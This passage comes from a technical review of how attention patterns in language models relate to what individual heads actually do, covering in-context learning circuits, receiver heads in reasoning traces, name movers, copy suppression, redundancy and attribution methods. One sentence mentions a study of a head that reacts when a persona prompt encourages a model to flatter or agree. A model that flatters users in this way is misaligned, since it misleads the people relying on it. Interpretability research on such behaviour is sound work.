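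In a harder test, they removed the examples and kept only the stored vectors of the label words and formatting such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| What remained of the examples | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9 | 56.8 |
| Vectors of label words and formatting | 45.0 | 55.6 |
| Vectors of random other words and formatting | 40.0 | 31.5 |
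| The best of 20 such random sets | 41.7 | 52.3 |
| Label words and formatting as plain text | 38.8 | 40.8 |

The last row uses the same words, but their vectors contained no information from the example texts. The gap of almost 15 points in GPT-J therefore shows that the stored vectors contained useful information from those texts. But the best random set came within about 3 points of the label words, so other words can hold much of this information too. Wang and colleagues chose that set because its answers agreed most often with those from the full prompt.

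*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examines the same route in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts used arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints, so the models had to learn the labels' meaning from the prompt. About 20 heads write the class of each example sentence into the vector at its label. About 90 heads in higher layers then attend from the last position to labels whose examples match the new sentence's class.

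They tested the label's key and value separately, patching each from a changed prompt. When they swapped the two labels throughout the prompt in Qwen3-4B, the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86 percent of the swap's effect. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the odds of the right answer by a factor of about 18. Patching only the label tokens' keys in layers 21 to 29 lowered the odds by a factor of about 10. A different sentence of the same class had almost no effect.

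An example's class therefore helps determine which label the last position attends to, while the value supplies the label itself. Rollout can't make this distinction because it takes the attention weights as given. It would show the example's text passing through the label to the last position, although the text acts mainly by changing the weights.

Gao and Gao also place the first hop later in the model than Wang and colleagues did. The heads that write the class into the label are in layers 10 to 23 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, and in Llama-3.2-3B the first seven layers contribute very little. Wang and colleagues found the strongest effect in the first five layers, but they blocked attention from the label words to everything before them, including the formatting, so they may have disrupted more than this one step. Gao and Gao also found that only about 60 percent of the effect of switching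 class passes through the heads that read the labels, so this route is the main one they identified but not the only one.

### Sentences in reasoning text

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This gives information another route, because the model turns a vector into a word and then reads that word as part of its input. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied such text sentence by sentence in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. They used one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten maths problems, with the solutions averaging 144 sentences each.

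In one study, researchers averaged each head's attention weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, which gave a map with one row and one column per sentence. They then averaged each column to measure how much attention a sentence received from later sentences, leaving out pairs less than four sentences apart. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated their attention on a few earlier sentences. The 16 most selective heads tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between heads, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. These sentences usually stated a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work. Sentences that carried out calculations received little attention.

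Bogdan and colleagues compared this measure with two interventions. In the first, they blocked all later attention to a sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how the model's predictions for the following text changed. In the second, resampling, they had the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. They then compared the outcomes, using the continuations from before the sentence only if they replaced it with one of different meaning.

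| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and blocking | 0.19 |
| Blocking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Blocking and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

The agreement is consistent but weak. Attention and resampling correlated positively in 18 of the 20 solutions, but a correlation of 0.22 means that one ranking accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The agreement is weak partly because the interventions measure different things. Blocking leaves the written text unchanged and tests direct links, while resampling lets the rest of the solution change too. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it receives, and blocking gives the model an unusual input.

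One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied the five digits by four and got 20. Sentence 13 (counting from zero) proposed converting the number to decimal first, which led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling ranked this sentence as the most important in the solution. Blocking revealed other links, including one between the sentence where the model decided to check its answer of 20 and a much later one that explained the mistake.

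*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses receiver heads to find influential sentences in a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, but classifies those sentences' roles in the reasoning separately.

Bogdan and colleagues found some evidence that receiver heads matter by deleting them. The intact model was right 64.1 percent of the time on 32 maths problems. Accuracy fell to 27.7 percent when they deleted the 512 most selective of its 1,920 heads, and to 37.3 percent when they deleted mostly other heads from the same layers. Deleting 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference.

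## Can a head's role be read from its attention pattern?

Names such as "receiver head" and "previous-token head" describe where a head attends, but a head's role is what it does to the model's output over a range of inputs: when it acts, what it adds to the residual stream, and which predictions become more or less probable as a result. The range matters because a head can behave differently on a researcher's test prompts than on ordinary text.

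### Heads that attend alike and have opposite effects

In the name-completion task described earlier, GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. On their test sentences, the model's average preference for the right name corresponded to odds of about 35 to 1.

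Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes, to find heads that affect the model's output directly. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the model's output without passing through another head. For three heads, which they call name movers, the swap lowered the odds of the right name, so these heads normally raise them. For two others, which they call negative name movers, the swap raised the odds. All five heads attend strongly to "Mary" from the last position.

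The algebra shows why the attention maps of these heads can't tell them apart. Let u_t be the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of token t, from which the model computes the token's probability. Leaving out the final normalisation, the direct effect of a head at position i reading position j is

A_ij (u_t · W_O W_V x_j)

The attention weight A_ij is never negative, so the sign comes from the part in brackets. If two heads both have a weight of 0.6 on "Mary", and the part in brackets is 5 for the first and −5 for the second, their effects on the score are +3 and −3. The first head multiplies the odds of "Mary" against any other token by about 20, and the second divides them by about 20.

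To measure what a head writes, Wang and colleagues took the vectors of names after the first MLP, multiplied them by W_O W_V and converted the results into rankings of the vocabulary. For the name movers, the name ranked among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. When they reversed the sign, the figures were 98 percent for the negative name movers and 12 percent for an average head.

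In the same circuit, two heads attend from the second "John" to the token after the first "John", as induction heads do, but they serve a different purpose. Later heads use their output mainly to locate the first "John", which lets the name movers avoid that position. Wang and colleagues patched these two heads together with two that attend to the first "John" itself. Changing the position they signalled had at least 88 percent of the effect of patching the later heads, while changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8 percent.

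### Copy suppression

One of the negative name movers is head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero). On the name task, it seems to work against the model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied it on ordinary web text and found that it usually does something useful, in three steps:

1. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love", because the word has just appeared.
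2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love", the token that the model is about to repeat.
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

The head's matrices fit this description. For 84.7 percent of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's score is among the ten that fall most. When the researchers built a query from the prediction of a single token, that token's own key matched it best in 95.7 percent of cases.

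McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered each token's own score. They replaced the rest with averages. If D_kept is the resulting change in the model's predictions, and D_none is the change from replacing the head's whole direct output with its average, the share explained is

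1 − D_kept / D_none

This came to 76.9 percent. The description doesn't specify exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly, and there is less evidence from other models.

The description "opposes the right answer" is therefore true of head 10.7 on one task but misleading as an account of its role. Its attention can be misleading too. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that the head also scores highly as an induction head, but McDougall and colleagues found that on repeated random text it lowered the score of the token due to come next more than any other head in GPT-2 small.

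### One head, several jobs

Many heads do more than one thing. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that raises the probability of the next item in a series, completes acronyms, and copies earlier tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most closely tied to each head in GPT-2 small. A feature is a recurring direction in a model's vectors that people can often label. These features were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90 percent of the heads do at least two jobs. The method could miss a single abstract job behind features that look unrelated, so the true share may be lower. The paper confirmed two jobs for head 10.2 by deleting each head in layer 10 on two artificial datasets and finding that deleting 10.2 did the most damage on both.

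*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that has three jobs. It attends from "776" to "1" in years such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and links each newline to an earlier one, which helps the model calculate the width of a line. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three jobs. This is a favourable case for reading a head's role from its attention pattern, since all three jobs are visible in the maps. But the maps didn't show that the head attends strongly within a year only if the year is from 1000 to 1986. Luger and colleagues found this limit by trying one year after another in the same prompt.

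A head that seems to do several jobs can also be doing just one. Another head in the same model helps choose answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. It seems to find whatever content the model is about to repeat, such as the right option or the name of the next speaker. Luger and colleagues think this is one general job, but they haven't yet described it precisely enough to test.

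A head may also have a role in one kind of text and none in another. For example, one head in Llama-2-7B is active on code and dormant on prose.

### One job, several heads

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. Only four of the eight most important backup heads had behaved much like name movers before the removal. Two had attended equally to both names, and two had favoured "John". It would therefore have been hard to predict from their normal attention patterns what these heads would do.

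McDougall and colleagues explain part of this takeover. A backup head attends less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once those heads are deleted. The negative heads attend less to the name when it is no longer predicted, and so stop lowering its score. This change in the negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the compensation by later heads.

Redundancy also makes it hard to know when a list of heads is complete. The 26-head circuit reproduced 87 percent of GPT-2's preference for the right name. Wang and colleagues then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is complete. Removing randomly chosen sets or whole classes of heads did affect both about equally. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the gap between the two almost as large as GPT-2's original preference.

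In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) define a head's role by its effect alone, without using its attention pattern. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and train the gates to make correct text more probable, once with slight pressure to open the gates and once with slight pressure to close them. If a head's gate stays open both times, the head helps with the task. If it stays closed both times, the head interferes. If the gate opens in the first run and closes in the second, the head is irrelevant.

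The results changed with the random starting point. On grammar tasks, 68 to 73 percent of heads in four Llama 3 models helped in at least one of ten runs, but at most 1.5 percent helped in all ten. On maths tasks, 18 to 38 percent helped in all ten runs. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each do a task, so a head's role depends on which others are active.

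### Which property of the two tokens matched?

A bright cell shows that a query matched a key, but any two words share many properties, and the cell doesn't show which of them produced the match. In GPT-2 small, head 1.5 attends from "cat" to "dog" and from "red" to "green". It doesn't attend from "cat" to other occurrences of "cat", so a preference for similar words doesn't fully explain the pattern. If the text contains no related word, the head attends to the first token.

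The explanation is in M, the combined query and key matrix. Its symmetric part, which reproduces the behaviour by itself, gives two tokens x and y the logit

Σ_k λ_k (p_k · x)(p_k · y)

up to a constant, where the p_k are perpendicular directions and the λ_k are numbers called eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue rewards tokens for being alike along its direction, and a negative one penalises them. Suppose one direction represents the category and has an eigenvalue of 1, while the other distinguishes words within a category and has an eigenvalue of −1. Let "cat" be (2, 1), "dog" (2, −1) and "red" (0, 1). Then "cat" scores 4 + 1 = 5 with "dog", 4 − 1 = 3 with itself, and 0 − 1 = −1 with "red". In the real head, 33 of 64 eigenvalues are negative, and shrinking them makes words attend to themselves more. This establishes how the head chooses where to read, but not what its output is for.

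Luger and colleagues describe a harder case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One head attends between places and people, and it is easy to mistake for a head that links a place to what belongs there. They generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. A country's query points away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and is nearly orthogonal to the keys of foreign cities (0.01).

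The same head once attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to "a", so nobody could have found the relation by reading the two tokens alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08.

### Grouping heads by attention profile

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, September 2026) tested on a larger scale whether a task needs the heads that have a recognisable pattern. Seventeen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters had to predict the next word in sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk". The sequences followed eight abstract patterns. People had solved a version with icons while researchers recorded their eye movements and brain activity by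 EEG.

For every pair of patterns, the researchers measured how much the average EEG signal from the front of the scalp differed and how much each attention head's output differed. A head's brain score is the correlation between the two sets of 28 differences. The researchers took the 20 heads with the highest brain scores in Llama-3.1-70B and grouped them by how the last position attended to the seven visible items. Nine "novelty" heads favoured the item that appeared only once, seven "repetition" heads favoured repeated items, and four formed a third group.

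Pinier and colleagues used the average profiles of the novelty and repetition groups as templates to rank every head in all 17 models. They also ranked heads by how well each head represented the abstract pattern across languages and answer formats (the concept score), and by how much restoring its output helped a model given scrambled examples (the function-vector score). An earlier paper, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), had found almost no overlap between the top heads on these two measures. The researchers then zeroed heads in the order of each ranking. The table compares the average loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing the same number of random heads.

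| Ranking used for removal | Largest extra loss (points) | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector score | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Repetition profile | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Novelty profile | 0.3 at most | Any |

Groups of novelty-like heads appeared in all 17 models, but removing novelty heads mostly did less damage than removing random heads. Function-vector heads also tended to attend to the item that appeared once, so where a head attended didn't show whether the task depended on it.

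The finding about novelty heads is weaker than it looks in the table, because the random heads came from different layers. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-70B, removing 130 repetition heads lowered performance by 5.5 points, while removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers lowered it by 15. The low damage in the main test may therefore be partly due to which layers contain the highest-ranked novelty heads. "Novelty" is also a loose category that fits 47 percent of all heads. In five of the eight patterns, the item that appears once is also the answer, so heads with this profile could equally be attending to the answer. Zeroing a head can also miss its importance if other heads take over its function.

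*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a single head. This head's attention shifted more than any other's when a prompt contained a persona that encouraged the model to flatter or agree, but removing the head barely changed the output.

### Splitting attention logits into pairs of features

Several methods go beyond the map and ask why a head attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a report from Anthropic, use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features. If the features at the reading position are f_a and those at the source are g_b, the logit becomes

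(1/√d) Σ_a Σ_b f_aᵀ M g_b

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features miss. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so sorting the terms by size shows which properties matched.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when "red" replaces "yellow". Different heads attend from the colour to "banana" in the two prompts. In "concordance" heads, the pairing of yellow with banana raises the attention logit and the pairing of red with banana lowers it. In "discordance" heads, the effects are reversed. When researchers added a red feature and reduced a yellow one in these heads' queries, attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

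Kamath and colleagues list several failures of the method. It explains each logit separately, although the resulting attention weight also depends on the other logits in the row. Features that keep a head from attending somewhere can be decisive, but finding them still takes manual inspection. In a multiple-choice example, the features missed some terms, which hid how the model had recognised the right answer. The examples also ignore the effect of position.

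### Tracing the signals that cause attention

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, handle the competition between positions directly. Their method, ACC++, has four steps:

1. Choose a head and two tokens that it links.
2. Split the vector at each position into the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs.
3. Split each output again along the directions to which the head's query and key matrices respond. Each piece is a possible signal.
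4. Estimate how much each piece contributes to the attention weight after the softmax, then remove the largest pieces until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention.

A language model then writes a short description of each signal from texts in which it is strong.

In GPT-2 small, the method shows that head 9.9, one of the name movers, uses different signals to find the right name in different sentences. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", so head 9.9 attends from "to" to "Kelly". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right name, "Justin", comes first in the pair, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel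 structure. The attention maps for both sentences would show the same link from the last word to the right name.

The descriptions work for only some signals. A second language model checked each description against texts with a strong signal and against random texts. It accepted the description significantly more often for the strong-signal texts in 63 percent of cases for GPT-2 small, 50 percent for Pythia-160M and 31 percent for Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues therefore call the descriptions suggestive. They also choose the threshold by a rule of thumb and can't trace why an MLP produced a signal. As with feature pairs, the method explains where a head attends, so the head's effect on the output needs a separate test.

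### Comparing weight matrices

A head's matrices don't depend on any particular prompt. In GPT-2 small, each one connects the 768-number residual stream to a space of only 64 dimensions. Yamagiwa and colleagues compare the space one head writes to with the space a later head reads from, using

Σ cos² θ_k, with k running from 1 to 64

where the θ_k are the angles between the two spaces. The sum is 64 if the spaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If they share three directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 3. Two random spaces of this size would score about 5.3.

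The heads with the highest overlaps included many from the name-completion circuit, and the measure identified these better than an older one from Elhage and colleagues (0.395 compared with 0.265 on a combined score for precision and recall). Head 4.7 also stood out because its spaces overlap with those of many other heads, and its attention map then showed that it mostly attends to the current token.

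Yamagiwa and colleagues stress that the overlap doesn't identify what a head does. It doesn't show which tokens are involved, and it missed some links that Wang and colleagues had confirmed by patching. Yamagiwa's team tested it only on models with fewer than a billion parameters. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) goes further by checking whether a head's matrices map words to related words, such as translations. Heads often implemented several relations, and 20 to 36 percent of the heads it could classify suppressed the related word for at least one relation.

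### What patterns are good for

One run of Llama-3.1-70B on a prompt produces the attention maps of all 5,120 heads, whereas deleting each head in turn takes 5,120 runs. Attention patterns are therefore a practical way to find candidate heads for a given role, and tools such as AP-MAE can sort the patterns automatically.

Attention patterns can also point to important heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) called a head in a translation model positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90 percent of the time. These heads largely coincided with the ones ranked most important by relevance scores, which are calculated by tracing predictions back through the network. Kadem and Zheng cite the same paper as finding that positional heads were among the least important when removed, which conflicts with those scores.

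Previous-token heads are the best case for reading a role from a pattern, because their pattern suggests that they move exactly the information the induction circuit needs. Wang and colleagues started from function instead. They used path patching to find the heads that supply the induction heads' keys, and found that these attend mainly to the previous token. Using only the weights, Yamagiwa and colleagues found large overlaps between previous-token heads and induction heads. Li's experiments also linked the previous-token diagonal to copying, but most strong previous-token heads had little effect, so the pattern identifies the kind of information a head moves more reliably than the head's importance.

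### From a pattern to a supported claim

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) proposes ranking heads by how varied their outputs are, selecting those whose attention pattern suits the task, and then deleting that group, with matched random heads deleted separately as a control. The cases above suggest a fuller procedure.

1. State the claim as a prediction about the output. "This head copies names" predicts that a name becomes more probable when the head attends to it. "This head attends to names" predicts nothing about the output.
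2. Measure the pattern on ordinary text as well as on test prompts, then change one property of the tokens at a time. This is how Luger and colleagues found the cut-off at 1986 and the effect of Zambia.
3. Check what the head writes. The size of the weighted value shows whether it adds much, and its direction shows which tokens it favours or opposes.
4. Replace the head's output with an average from comparable prompts, and compare the damage with that from other heads in the same layers. If little changes, look for backups and remove them together with the head before calling it unimportant.
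5. Keep only the claimed behaviour and delete the rest of the head's output, as McDougall and colleagues did. The share of the effect that survives shows how much of the head the claim covers.
6. Limit the claim to the model and texts tested. For head 10.7, it would be that on web text, copy suppression accounts for about 77 percent of the head's direct effect on GPT-2 small's predictions.
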